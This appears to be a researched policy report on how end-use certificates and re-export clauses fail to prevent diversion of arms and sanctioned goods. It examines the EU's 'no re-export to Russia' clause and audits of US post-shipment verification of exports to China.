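Bulgaria told the UN Security Council in a letter that its foreign ministry had verified a number of the certificates through Togo's embassy in Moscow. If any of the forgeries were among them, the embassy confirmed fakes, either by mistake or knowingly. A Bulgarian government commission found no evidence that officials or companies had knowingly broken the sanctions, but it acknowledged weaknesses in the country's export controls, including poor coordination between agencies.

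The quantities were a better clue than the signatures or seals, and an officer could have questioned them without leaving the office. Bulgaria shipped 6,300 anti-tank rockets to Togo, a small country whose army had no apparent need for them. Every deal also went through the same Sofia trading company, which worked through a branch in Gibraltar, and the same airline, Air Cess, which belonged to the arms trafficker Victor Bout's network, flew the cargo.

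### Genuine certificates that name the wrong buyer

A front company buys goods for somebody not named on the papers. Its signature is real, its address may be too, and its government can truthfully confirm that it exists. Front companies have become important in smuggling AI servers. In the arms trade, the same weakness appeared in a large shipment of Bosnian weapons in 2005, although nobody has shown that the dealers involved were fronts.

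Bosnia had huge stocks of arms left over from its war, and an EU military mission helped its authorities supervise exports. In early 2005, the Bosnian authorities received a Swiss import certificate together with a privately issued end-user certificate. The import certificate covered 30,000 Kalashnikov-type rifles, nearly 2,900 machine guns and 59 million rounds of ammunition, all supposedly going to Switzerland. Bromley and Griffiths found that only 4,272 of the rifles, and perhaps 2,273 machine guns, went there. The other arms exported under the certificate went to government forces in Iraq. The EU mission counted 11,960 rifles and about 25 million rounds sent to Iraq on the basis of Swiss import certificates.

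The Swiss certificate was genuine, so the Swiss authorities would have confirmed it if a Bosnian official had telephoned them. Swiss law required the importer either to prove with customs receipts that the goods had arrived or to return the certificate. The broker cancelled his import licence in August 2005, after the deadline had passed and the last shipment had left for Iraq. Swiss authorities opened an investigation in late 2007. The broker maintains that somebody else used the documents without his knowledge.

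British import licences failed in much the same way. Dealers used them to get permission to export more than 100,000 rifles from Bosnia. At least 78,000 reached Britain, but at least one shipment went to Iraqi government forces instead. Bromley and Griffiths trace part of the problem to the law, which dated from the start of the Second World War, when anyone licensed to import arms was almost certainly buying for the British government. Officials then had little reason to ask where the arms would end up. Between 2003 and 2005, the government issued import licences for more than 200,000 Kalashnikovs.

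The recipient in both cases was a recognised government, which may be why the diversions caused little scandal. The same papers would have worked just as well for supplying a rebel army. Their wording did not reveal the actual destination, and the most promising check was to compare the quantity on each licence with the quantity customs officers saw arrive.

A person checking a certificate can sometimes spot a wrong name but be unable to do anything about it. Bromley and Griffiths describe a certificate, supposedly from Tanzania, that followed good practice by naming the exporter, the intermediary and the end user. A different intermediary then used it to apply for a licence, and the exporting country's law did not forbid this.

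### Promises broken after delivery

In 2009 the Swiss company RUAG Ammotec sold ammunition to Qatar, which promised not to re-export it. Two years later, Libyan rebels were using it against Muammar Gaddafi. The Qatari government blamed "an error in military logistics", according to *Tackling (Arms)Diversion* (Camello, 2020). Whatever the real reason, Qatar can hardly have planned in 2009 to supply an uprising that began in 2011. Its promise was probably sincere, and even a careful check by Swiss officials at the time could not have found a flaw in it.

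The fullest evidence on broken promises comes from *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) by Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that sends investigators to war zones to record weapons and trace where they came from. Between July 2014 and November 2017, its teams documented 1,832 weapons and 40,984 pieces of ammunition that Iraqi, Kurdish and other forces had recovered from the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

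Tracing begins with the marks a factory puts on its products. A lot number identifies the batch, and a serial number identifies the item. The investigators photographed these marks and asked the producing country's government to look them up in its export records. If the records survived, they showed the buyer, the date of export and the end-use certificate.

One of the items was the launch tube of a guided anti-tank missile, which Iraqi police recovered in Ramadi. Bulgaria's records showed that it had exported the tube to the US Army on 12 December 2015 through Kiesler Police Supply, an Indiana company. The Army's certificate named the United States as the end user. Iraqi forces had the tube by 9 February 2016, so in at most 59 days it had passed from Bulgaria into American possession, then to someone in the Syrian war, then to the Islamic State, and across the border to a battle in Iraq.

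Export records and battlefield finds show only where a weapon's journey began and ended, so the investigators looked for matching numbers elsewhere to trace the route in between. In December 2016, a Syrian rebel group published photographs of its fighters with a missile of the same type and lot number as the tube from Ramadi. Its serial number was 365 and the Ramadi tube's was 286, so the two had probably travelled in the same consignment.

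The match was even closer for some Romanian rockets. Romania delivered 9,252 to the US Army on 4 December 2014, under a certificate with a re-export clause. A video the Islamic State released in July 2016 showed a crate of rockets from this lot among equipment captured from the New Syrian Army, a rebel group that the United States had armed and trained. Investigators found other rockets from the lot in an Islamic State convoy near Fallujah, and later in Mosul and Tal Afar. They could not prove that any of these came from that crate, and the United States had also armed the Iraqi army. But they saw no similar rockets in Iraqi stocks, which makes a route through Syria much more likely.

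In most of the American cases, the United States had promised in writing to be the only end user and to ask before passing the weapons on, but it did not ask. Saudi Arabia broke the same kind of promise. In July 2014, its defence ministry signed a certificate stating that Bulgarian rockets were for the Royal Saudi Land Forces. Bulgaria shipped them in December 2014, and by February 2016 Iraqi police had recovered one from the Islamic State in Ramadi. Conflict Armament Research believes that both governments gave the weapons to Syrian opposition groups, from which the Islamic State captured or otherwise obtained them.

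Neither government answered the investigators' questions. When the study came out, a Pentagon spokesman did not dispute that the Islamic State had obtained US-supplied weapons, according to a Washington Post report carried by NDTV. He said American advisers monitored "wherever possible" how the Syrian forces they were arming used their weapons.

The American promises may not have been honest when they were made. BuzzFeed News' *Blowback* reported that the real customer for the missile in Ramadi appeared to have been the CIA, which was secretly buying arms for Syrian rebels. If so, the certificate was false from the start, and the Army was acting as a front for the CIA. Bulgarian officials could not have told whether the certificate was false by examining it, because the signature and the ministry behind it were real.

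The type of weapon did give them one reason for suspicion. The Small Arms Survey suggests that licensing officers should be suspicious when a country orders weapons that its own forces are not known to use. All the diverted American and Saudi purchases that Conflict Armament Research identified were of Soviet-designed types, and the US Army has an office that buys such ammunition for partner forces. A Bulgarian official might well have guessed that the Army meant to give the missiles to someone else, and could have asked who would receive them, although few governments are willing to question the United States about its secret operations.

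Serial numbers give the firmest evidence of diversion when an entire delivery reappears. In 2015, Czechia sold seven attack helicopters to the United Arab Emirates under a licence that forbade passing them on. UN investigators later obtained a 2017 purchase contract from the Libyan National Army, which controlled eastern Libya and was subject to an arms embargo. Domit and colleagues report that the contract listed 11 helicopters, seven of them with the serial numbers of the Czech ones.

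### Promises with disputed words

A buyer can also pass weapons on and deny that it has broken its promise. In the clearest example, the United Arab Emirates bought Swiss hand grenades in 2003 and 2004 and signed a declaration that it would not re-export them. It gave some to Jordan to help Jordan fight terrorism, and grenades from the batch later reached Syria.

Whether this broke the promise depends on what "re-export" means. If it means only selling goods abroad, a gift to a friendly government does not count. The Swiss authorities read it more broadly, as sending the goods to another country whether or not anyone pays, and treated the gift as diversion. Their reading is better because Switzerland wanted a say in who held the grenades, and a gift bypasses that as much as a sale does. But Domit and colleagues point out that the Swiss declaration did not define the word or distinguish re-export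 from a gift or a loan. A buyer could therefore have held the narrow view in good faith.

Even the terms of the promise are in doubt. Camello describes it as a commitment not to re-export the grenades to countries at war, which would have covered Syria but not Jordan.

A gap in a certificate's wording, such as a failure to cover gifts, is visible before anything ships, unlike a buyer's later decision to break a sincere promise. Switzerland closed that gap in 2012 with wording that covers transfers without payment. The Saudi certificate of 2014 forbade the buyer to re-export, lend or rent the rockets without written permission, which made the breach easier to establish but did not prevent it. There is still no standard wording. Almost all of the 75 documents that Domit and colleagues discuss had a re-export clause, in 19 different versions.

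A certificate can also omit the promise not to re-export. In 2002 and 2003, Romania sold rifles and rockets to an American company, United International Supplies, on the basis of international import certificates, which leave re-export to the importing state's controls. The orders included 20,000 anti-tank rockets and 22,000 rifles, of which Romania delivered 12,000. Some of the weapons later turned up with the Islamic State. Conflict Armament Research found no broken promise to Romania, because Romania had not asked for one, and concluded that import certificates do little to deter diversion. Any official who read the certificates could have noticed that they lacked a re-export clause.

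### Weapons lost or captured

Bulgaria sold a machine gun to Iraq's defence ministry in April 2005 and anti-tank rockets in 2010 and 2011. The sales were legal, and the weapons reached the destination stated in the papers. In June 2014, the Islamic State captured Mosul and a large part of the Iraqi army's stocks. It immediately moved weapons west to attack the Syrian town of Kobane, which it besieged from September 2014 to January 2015. In February 2015, Conflict Armament Research's investigators found the machine gun there, with one of the rockets and 19 boxes of Serbian ammunition supplied for Iraqi forces in December 2004.

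Iraq had lost the weapons in a war, not re-exported them, so the re-export clause did not apply. A promise to guard them would have been more relevant, but the soldiers in Mosul could not have kept it. When Bulgaria sold the machine gun, the Islamic State did not yet exist under that name, and no one reading the certificate could have foreseen that Mosul would fall nine years later.

A licensing office can still ask whether the buyer can keep control of what it buys. The Small Arms Survey lists this among the risks that officials should weigh before granting a licence, along with the buyer's intentions and the reliability of intermediaries. Officials can judge it from the state of the buyer's armouries, the discipline of its troops and the strength of its enemies. Weapons can also outlast the government that promised to secure them. More than 60 per cent of the Islamic State weapons that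 investigators could date were made before 1990, which means that many of the original buyers had been responsible for them for decades.

### How, but not how often

These cases come from people who went looking for failures, so they cannot show how common failure is. Conflict Armament Research had recorded more than 11,000 cases of diversion in 23 countries by 2018, according to Camello, but nobody knows how many weapons stayed with their intended users over the same period. The 75 certificates have the same limitation. Nearly all of them contained a re-export clause, but the reviewers had collected only certificates linked to diverted weapons, so the collection would look the same even if 99 in every 100 re-export clauses worked.

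The cases also don't show which kind of failure is most common. American-made weapons often appeared in Islamic State propaganda, but they made up only 2 per cent of the weapons that investigators recorded from the group. The share may be low because the group's fighters could get ammunition for Soviet-designed rifles more easily, or because soldiers, who prize American-calibre rifles, took them before the investigators arrived.

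Some weapons are also much easier to trace than others. Small-calibre cartridges made up almost 93 per cent of the ammunition in the sample, and they rarely carry lot numbers once they are out of their boxes. For many older weapons, the export records no longer exist. New rockets in marked crates are far easier to trace, and governments are their main buyers. The published cases may therefore exaggerate the role of broken government promises compared with other causes, such as corrupt officers selling old rifles. Even when serial numbers point to a particular user, they may not show how the weapons were diverted. Near Mosul, investigators found 122 Chinese machine guns with serial numbers so close together that the guns must have been meant for a single user, but the numbers alone do not show whether that user sold them, gave them away or lost them.

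Other failures never come to light. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* notes that diversion is usually secret and often happens in remote places, and that few governments have the staff to look for it. An exporting government may also prefer not to find diversion, because it could lose a lucrative contract or offend an ally. The known cases therefore undercount failures, but a reader who sees only those cases will tend to overestimate how often certificates fail. The cases alone can't show which error is larger. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to choose certificates without knowing their outcomes and then visit the buyers.

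## Has the EU's compulsory "no re-export to Russia" clause worked?

Since 20 March 2024, the European Union has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with most foreign buyers. This is the closest public precedent for a flow-down clause, because the law makes private companies restrict resale in their own contracts. The clause has not stopped the trade, since such goods have continued to reach Russia through third countries, but it is much harder to tell whether the clause has reduced it.

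### What the law requires

The rule is Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main law on trade with Russia. The EU already banned exports of the goods it covers to Russia, directly or through another country, but that ban does not bind a Turkish or Kyrgyz company that buys the goods and resells them. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1494* (2025), a later amendment, repeats the EU's position that its sanctions "do not have extra-territorial effect" and do not bind companies incorporated under the laws of other countries. American export law, by contrast, continues to apply to goods after they leave the United States. Because member states can punish the exporter but usually not the foreign buyer, the EU requires the exporter to get a contractual promise from the buyer not to re-export the goods to Russia.

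The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024), a set of official answers to exporters' questions, lists the goods covered as aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items". The last group consists of goods that Western governments believe Russia wants for its weapons. It ranges from capacitors and ball bearings to automated machine tools, so it would probably include the Danish milling machine if a computer controls it.

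The clause is compulsory for sales to any country outside the EU except eleven partners: the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Iceland. Turkey is not on that list, so the Danish firm would need the clause in its contract with the distributor in Istanbul. Since June 2024, exporters have not needed it in contracts with foreign public authorities or international organisations, but they must tell their own government about such contracts. This exemption is generous, because governments have broken the same kind of promise in the arms trade.

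The EU phased the rule in. From 20 March 2024, contracts concluded on or after 19 December 2023 had to contain the clause. Parties to older contracts had to add it only if deliveries remained after 1 January 2025. The clause therefore first covered both old and new contracts in 2025, which affects how the trade figures should be read.

Exporters may choose their own wording, but the clause must contain "adequate remedies". The Commission says these should be reasonably strong and aim to deter the buyer, and gives contract termination and a financial penalty as examples. An exporter must be able to prove to its national authority that the clause is in the contract, and must report any breach as soon as it learns of one. The Commission also says that exporters should not sell to a buyer who refuses the clause, and for the listed goods the law itself forbids such a sale.

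The EU's sanctions on Belarus contain a parallel rule, set out in Better Regulation's *Article 8g* (2024), so the distributor in Istanbul may also have to promise not to re-export to Belarus.

### What the buyer promises about resellers

The Commission offers exporters a template clause, which it recommends in particular for buyers in places with a high risk of circumvention. Its five paragraphs place quite different demands on the buyer.

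| Paragraph | What the buyer must do | Result or effort? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not sell, export or re-export the goods to Russia or for use there, directly or indirectly | Result |
| 2 | Use its best efforts to ensure that nobody further down the chain, including resellers, defeats the purpose of the ban | Effort |
| 3 | Set up and maintain an adequate system for detecting such conduct | The system must exist, but it need not catch everything |
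| 4 | Accept that breaking any of the first three paragraphs lets the exporter seek remedies, including termination and a penalty | Consequence of a breach |
| 5 | Report problems immediately, and supply information about compliance within two weeks of a request | Result |

Paragraph 1 requires the buyer to achieve a result in its own dealings, so the buyer is in breach if that result does not come about, however hard it tried. For the dealings of everyone after the buyer, the template mostly requires effort, a duty the buyer breaches only if it does not try hard enough.

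Suppose the distributor sells the milling machine to the pump factory in Izmir, the factory sells it to a trader in Kyrgyzstan, and the trader sends it to a Russian arms plant. The Danish firm finds out from a photograph showing the machine's serial number. The distributor has probably not broken paragraph 1, unless it knew the plan and used the factory as a go-between, which would make this an indirect sale. The Danish firm therefore has to show that the distributor did too little to prevent or detect the resale. If the distributor checked the factory against a sanctions list, kept a letter about the pumps and telephoned once a year, a court or arbitrator would have to decide whether that was enough, because the template does not define "best efforts" or "adequate". The photograph would be enough to prove a breach if the distributor had guaranteed that the machine would never reach Russia.

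The weaker duty makes sense because a distributor cannot control what happens three sales later. Asked to guarantee that the goods won't reach Russia, an honest distributor might refuse or charge a great deal for the risk, while a dishonest one would sign anyway. But because the duty requires only effort, finding a machine in a Russian factory doesn't prove a breach by the one company that signed.

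The template does not expressly require the distributor to include a similar ban in its own contract with the factory. Passing the ban on is an obvious way to show best efforts, but the distributor could argue that it had done enough by other means. In a notice of April 2022, the Commission had suggested a stricter clause, in which the buyer would promise not to resell to anyone who had not made the same commitment about Russia and Belarus. Even that clause covers only one more sale, because it does not oblige the second buyer to get a promise from the third.

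In April 2026, the EU adopted a true flow-down clause for oil tankers to keep European ships out of the "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry Russian oil using irregular and high-risk shipping practices. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), when an EU owner sells a tanker to a buyer outside the EU, the contract must ban resale to Russia and commit the buyer to repeating the ban in any resale. The next buyer must put equivalent terms in its own contracts, including the duty to pass them on, so the ban is meant to apply however many times the tanker is resold.

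The same regulation protects sellers. If a foreign party breaks the clauses, it should bear the liability, not a seller who checked the buyer properly, obtained the clauses and acted in good faith. This makes honest sellers more willing to trade. But, as with other flow-down clauses, the European seller may have no way to sue a later owner who sends the tanker to Russia. Unlike capacitors, tankers can at least be followed by their identification numbers, which the seller has to give its national authority.

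### How goods reached Russia before the clause

The best-known research on diversion to Russia describes the problem the clause was meant to solve. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) compared monthly exports between pairs of countries, product by product. An early version, described in a presentation by Chupilkin and colleagues, covered 5,369 product lines from January 2017 to December 2022. Direct EU exports to Russia fell sharply after the sanctions of March 2022, while EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose.

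All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few border checks. A trader in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital, who has legally imported a European machine can send it to Russia by lorry, and customs officers have little reason to inspect the load. GTR's *Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs* reports that exports from Georgia also rose sharply, including recorded re-exports. Georgia lies on the land route to Russia from Turkey and Armenia.

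Chupilkin and colleagues also found a simpler method of evasion, in which goods leave Europe for a country beyond Russia, travel across Russia and never arrive. They detected this by comparing the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade. If Germany records 100 machines leaving for Kazakhstan and Kazakhstan records 60 arriving, 40 are missing. Missing goods do not always mean smuggling, because the two customs services may classify or date a shipment differently. But a gap that opens after sanctions begin, on a route through Russia, is good evidence of smuggling.

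A promise from the buyer is weak protection against goods that disappear in transit. The buyer in Kazakhstan can say that it never received the machine and knows nothing about it. The EU has dealt with this method by banning the transit of a growing list of goods through Russia, which removes the opportunity without relying on the buyer.

The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) said that the trade might be helping to circumvent sanctions, but on a limited scale, according to Usov's *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia*, using International Monetary Fund trade data, argues that the export boom to Central Asia and the Caucasus was too large to be serving local demand. Both can be right, because exports that are enormous for Kyrgyzstan may be small beside what Europe once sold to Russia. Brookings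 calls the extra exports a rounding error for Germany and Italy, the main EU sources of the trade. It thinks transshipment to Russia is highly likely, but concedes that the evidence is circumstantial.

According to the EBRD study, as GTR quotes it, the rerouting happened "not necessarily with the knowledge of the western exporter". If so, many European firms had sold to customers that looked ordinary. A clause can prompt such a firm to ask a customer about re-export for the first time, but it gives the firm no way to check whether the answer is true.

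Shipping records can show the individual companies behind these totals. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risk, traced an intermediary, Chip Space Electronics, that exported electronic components of EU origin to at least three Russian buyers between June and December 2023. Some of the components were high-priority items. The United States later sanctioned one of the buyers, Uniservice, for its part in making electronic equipment. Another trading company registered at the same address as Chip Space had sent American and European electronics to a Russian firm in 2022 and 2023. Kharon points out that these warning signs existed before any government listed Chip Space. A European supplier could have found some of them by searching for the address, but a signed no-re-export clause would not have revealed them.

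All of this evidence predates March 2024, so it helps explain why the EU wanted a clause but can't be used to judge how well the clause works.

### The figures for 2025

The most useful later figures come from the April 2026 regulation in which the Council of the EU explained why it was restricting exports to Kyrgyzstan. Compared with the period before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Kyrgyz imports of high-priority items from the EU were nearly nine times as high in the first ten months of 2025, and Kyrgyz exports of such items to Russia were thirteen times as high.

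By then, every ordinary contract between an EU exporter and a private Kyrgyz buyer for these goods should have contained the clause. Either many buyers broke their promise, or later buyers who had promised nothing sent the goods on, or exporters left the clause out. The figures do not show which of these happened, or how many of the items that went on to Russia came from Europe. Kyrgyzstan also buys electronics and machines from countries outside the EU, and the clause does not cover those. But a small economy has little obvious use for so many more of the goods that Russia's arms industry wants, and the Council concluded that the risk of circumvention was "continuing and particularly high".

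Flows of some high-priority items to Russia rose in 2025 from Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan as well as Kyrgyzstan, according to research covered in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*. According to that research, traders bring Western-made electronics into Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan as civilian goods, then move them across open borders into Russia.

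The EU's own blacklists give some idea of the problem in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. In April 2026 the EU added 60 entities to its list of those supporting Russia's arms industry, which tightens the limits on what EU exporters may sell them. Some were in Turkey, the Emirates, mainland China, Hong Kong and Thailand, according to *EU adopts additional sanctions against Russia and Belarus* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Three months later the EU added 51 more, and Baker McKenzie's *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package* (2026) lists a similar spread of countries, including India, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. These lists show that governments keep finding new intermediaries in the same places. They don't show how much any of them shipped, and a longer list may simply mean that investigators are working harder.

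### Why the figures cannot settle the question

The Council's Kyrgyz figures compare 2025 with the years before the war, so they don't show whether sales rose or fell after the clause began in March 2024. Judging the clause requires a comparison with the months just before then. Suppose the EU sold Kyrgyzstan 100 high-priority machines a month before the war and 900 a month in 2025, an increase of 800 per cent. If monthly sales were 1,500 at the start of 2024, they fell by 40 per cent after the clause began, but if they were 600, they rose by half.

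Monthly data would fill that gap, but they would not solve the harder problem of separating the clause's effect from other causes. While the clause was coming into force, the EU was also blacklisting foreign companies, extending the transit ban, cutting off foreign banks that helped Russia, and sending a special envoy to press governments whose trade looked suspicious. If high-priority exports to Kyrgyzstan had fallen, any of these measures might have been the cause. A fall might also mean that Russian buyers had switched to Chinese parts, or that traders had moved their business from Bishkek to Istanbul and were supplying Russia with as much as before.

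A rise wouldn't prove that the clause was useless either. Russia's demand for machine tools and electronics may have grown, and the rise might have been larger without the clause. Trade statistics also don't record the Russian orders that buyers turned down because of the clause's penalty.

The way the EU introduced the rule offers a better test. For most of 2024, two shipments of the same machine to the same country could differ only in whether their contracts had to contain the clause. A contract signed in January 2024 had to include it, but one signed in November 2023 did not yet need it. A researcher who could see the contracts and find out where the machines ended up could compare the two groups, which would have faced the same envoy, transit ban and demand from Russia.

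Even this test would be flawed, because customers with older contracts differ from new ones. A front company set up in January 2024 to supply Russia could only have a new contract, so the group with the clause might show more diversion even if the clause helped. The researcher could reduce this problem by comparing only buyers who had traded with Europe before the war. Outside economists would also have trouble getting the data, because published trade statistics include the product, country and month but not the date or terms of the contract. National authorities are in a far better position to do this work because they can ask exporters for proof of the clause.

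The breach reports that exporters must file would be more direct evidence, but a low number could mean either that buyers keep their promises or that exporters do not look very hard for breaches, since finding one would lose them a customer.

### The case for keeping it

The clause may still be worth having even though it has not stopped diversion, partly because it adds little burden. The Commission says that many EU companies already used such clauses as a normal precaution. When the clause is voluntary, a company that insists on it risks losing the sale to an EU competitor that doesn't. When every EU exporter must include it, the buyer can't avoid it by switching to another EU supplier, although it can still go to a supplier in China.

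The clause also makes it safer for an exporter to stop supplying a customer. Suppose the Danish firm has agreed to deliver ten machines and begins to suspect the distributor after the third. Without the clause, the distributor could sue if the firm withheld the other seven. The clause lets the firm require the distributor to provide information within two weeks, and end the contract if it finds a breach. The EU was worried enough about such lawsuits that in April 2026 it widened its protection for exporters against claims by companies in third countries, including customers they had stopped supplying.

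The threat of losing European business can change behaviour. The EU had banned transactions with certain foreign banks for helping trade with Russia, and in April 2026 it lifted the ban on five of them, in China and Tajikistan, after they ended the activities that had led to it. A seller's right to terminate a contract is a much weaker threat, because the buyer would lose only that seller. But a distributor that depends on a Danish manufacturer for machines and spare parts still has good reason to take it seriously.

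A company set up to supply Russia has no such reason. It can sign the clause, take a few deliveries and close. The penalty, which the template leaves as a blank percentage for the parties to fill in, means little if the company has no assets by the time anyone sues. The clause therefore probably restrains established distributors more than it restrains the intermediaries that matter most to Russia.

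The clause may also give exporters the false impression that getting it signed fulfils their duty. Kharon notes that EU companies can still be liable if they do not check their customers properly, and the Commission likewise treats such checks as a separate duty.

### What governments have added

Since 2025, the EU and the United Kingdom have introduced powers to stop a suspicious shipment even when the buyer has signed all the paperwork. In July 2025 the EU let member states require prior authorisation for exports of a broad list of goods, including integrated circuits and other electronics, to any third country. The power applies once the authorities have told the exporter that there is "sufficient reason to suspect" that the goods will end up in Russia or with Russian users. The Council of the EU made the power optional, so a shipment that needs permission in one member state may not need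 it in another.

The British version, called sanctions end-use controls, came into force on 13 May 2026 and works in much the same way. As Covington explains, an exporter needs a licence only after the government has sent it a notice identifying a risk that particular goods will be diverted. The notice can concern the goods, the route, the intermediary or the end user. Exporting without a licence after receiving a notice is a crime.

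Both powers let officials act on information the exporter may not have, such as intelligence about a buyer or a pattern in customs data. Officials can stop a shipment before it leaves, whereas the exporter usually learns of a broken clause after the goods have reached Russia. But the powers work only if the government suspects the right shipment in time. The clause covers every sale of the listed goods to a private buyer in a non-exempt country, including sales no official has looked at.

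The Kyrgyz restrictions go further, because they apply whether or not anyone suspects the particular buyer. In June 2023 the EU created the legal power to restrict exports to a third country, and it first used that power in its April 2026 sanctions package. EU exporters now need a licence or an exemption to send Kyrgyzstan machining centres or a category of communications equipment that includes network switches and routers. Machining centres can make precise metal parts for weapons, and armies use switches and routers for field networks and drones. The Council said the Kyrgyz authorities had not taken sufficient measures to keep such goods from going to Russia, despite repeated requests from its envoy.

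That decision is the strongest official evidence against relying on the clause alone. After more than two years' experience with the clause, including more than a year in which it also covered old contracts, the EU concluded that a buyer's signature was not enough for these goods in Kyrgyzstan. It found that the Kyrgyz state had failed to control its own exports, a problem that no clause between two companies can fix. The EU still uses clauses, as the tanker rule in the same package shows, but it now treats them as one safeguard among several. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a further package that would again target third countries that help Russia evade sanctions, according to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

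The Kyrgyz restrictions are also narrow. A Danish firm can no longer send a machining centre to Bishkek just because the buyer has signed a no re-export clause, but it can still send one to a distributor in Istanbul that has promised its best efforts to prevent re-export to Russia.

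## How many shipments are checked after delivery?

Governments check very few shipments after delivery. Until 2012, the United States was the only country that inspected exported arms, according to IANSA and IPIS's *Post-Shipment Control of Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022), a briefing by a network of arms-control groups and a Belgian research institute. In the year to September 2025, the US Commerce Department carried out 1,786 post-shipment verifications worldwide, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, it selected about one in 14,600 exports to China and Hong Kong for verification. It checks sensitive goods more often than that, but still rarely.

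### How an American check works

If the milling machine in Izmir came from Ohio, BIS might check whether the pump factory still has it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) divides such a check into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting.

Export compliance specialists at BIS search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky transactions, then ask a supervisor to approve a check. A shipment can qualify for a check even if it needed no licence. The specialists do most of this work by hand and have no common rule about how far back to look. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years.

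The factory usually learns of the visit when it is being scheduled. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the inspector arranges a date through the US embassy and the host government. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report on firearms exports, BIS guidance gives inspectors 60 days from the request to carry out a post-shipment verification and 14 days to carry out a pre-licence check. It is hard to tell whether inspectors meet these deadlines, because BIS's case-management system records when a supervisor opens and closes a check but not when the visit took place. For firearms, the average post-shipment verification stayed open for 91 days.

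Advance notice is hard to avoid because American officials cannot enter a Turkish factory without arranging the visit. How much the notice helps a dishonest buyer depends on the goods and on which promise the buyer broke. A factory that has sold its milling machine to Iran will struggle to get it back in a few weeks, but one that has kept the machine and used it to make missile parts only has to clear the parts out of the workshop. Goods that look alike are easier to fake, and smugglers of AI servers have presented dummy machines at an inspection.

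Before the inspection, the specialist tries to get the paperwork from the exporter, including the licence and its conditions, the invoice, the shipping documents and, if possible, photographs of the goods. An officer then goes to the factory, asks to see the machine and finds out what it is being used for. Afterwards the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified.

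BIS can also check an intermediary, which usually reveals less. In GAO's example, an officer might confirm that a freight forwarder passes goods on properly without finding out where they end up. A visit to the distributor in Istanbul could likewise find nothing wrong while the machine was on its way to Russia.

Back in the office, the specialist enters the result in the case-management system within five days of the check, and a supervisor decides the final rating. A favourable rating closes the case, while an unfavourable one should put the company on an internal watch list and can lead to an investigation. Even an accurate favourable rating describes only the day of the visit, and the factory could sell the machine a week later.

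### The figures for China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) reports the number of post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong over five years. The table shows its figures, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Selected for verification | Share | About one in |
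|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.0054% | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.0041% | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.0031% | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 0.0125% | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 0.0097% | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 0.0069% | 14,600 |

The yearly shares are approximate, because a verification approved in 2023 may concern a machine shipped in 2021. The low figures for 2020 to 2022 also coincide with the pandemic, when travel was difficult. But even in the year with the highest share, BIS selected only about one export in 8,000 for verification.

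The auditors found 99 of the 642 records still open months or years after they should have been closed. In 23 of these cases, nobody had made the verification visit. The goods involved were worth $1.75 million, but the public version of the audit does not show what they were because BIS asked the auditors to black out sensitive details.

For most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit but the specialist had yet to rate the result and send it to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this if the result is favourable and five if it is not. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, including eight for two years or more.

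The 23 missing visits barely change the share of exports that BIS checked. The delays may have done more harm, because they kept bad results from officials who needed them. In 13 cases the specialists had not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on the watch list, so a licensing officer considering such a company's next application would not have found it there. In five cases they had not opened a preliminary investigation. After the auditors asked, BIS added the companies to the list, opened investigations or did both.

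BIS managers did not know about the open cases until the audit. The case-management system cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to open records one at a time to find overdue checks. An earlier audit of fiscal years 2015 to 2017, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check*, had already found checks left open for years.

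BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations, that supervisors routinely monitor verifications and that they report regularly to the head of enforcement. It rejected their conclusion that it had "not taken adequate action to enforce export controls" for China, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement. That objection is reasonable, since the audit did not assess BIS's criminal investigations or penalties. But the auditors replied that the checks are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers have not diverted goods, and fining one exporter doesn't show where another exporter's machine is.

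### Looking for a better denominator

The 9.3 million exports in the table appear to include everything that American companies declared to customs, controlled or not. When the auditors made a similar comparison in their May report, BIS objected that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that farm products don't need national-security inspections. BIS is right, so the share of controlled goods that it checks must be higher than the table suggests.

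The audit does not give the number of controlled exports, but trade values allow a rough estimate. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reports that the United States exported $106.6 billion of goods to China in 2019, of which $1.7 billion needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Exemptions covered $1.2 billion of that, so only $500 million, or 0.5 per cent of exports to China, went under a licence. The worldwide share was similar in 2020, when BIS, by its own figures, licensed $6.5 billion of $1.4 trillion in exports.

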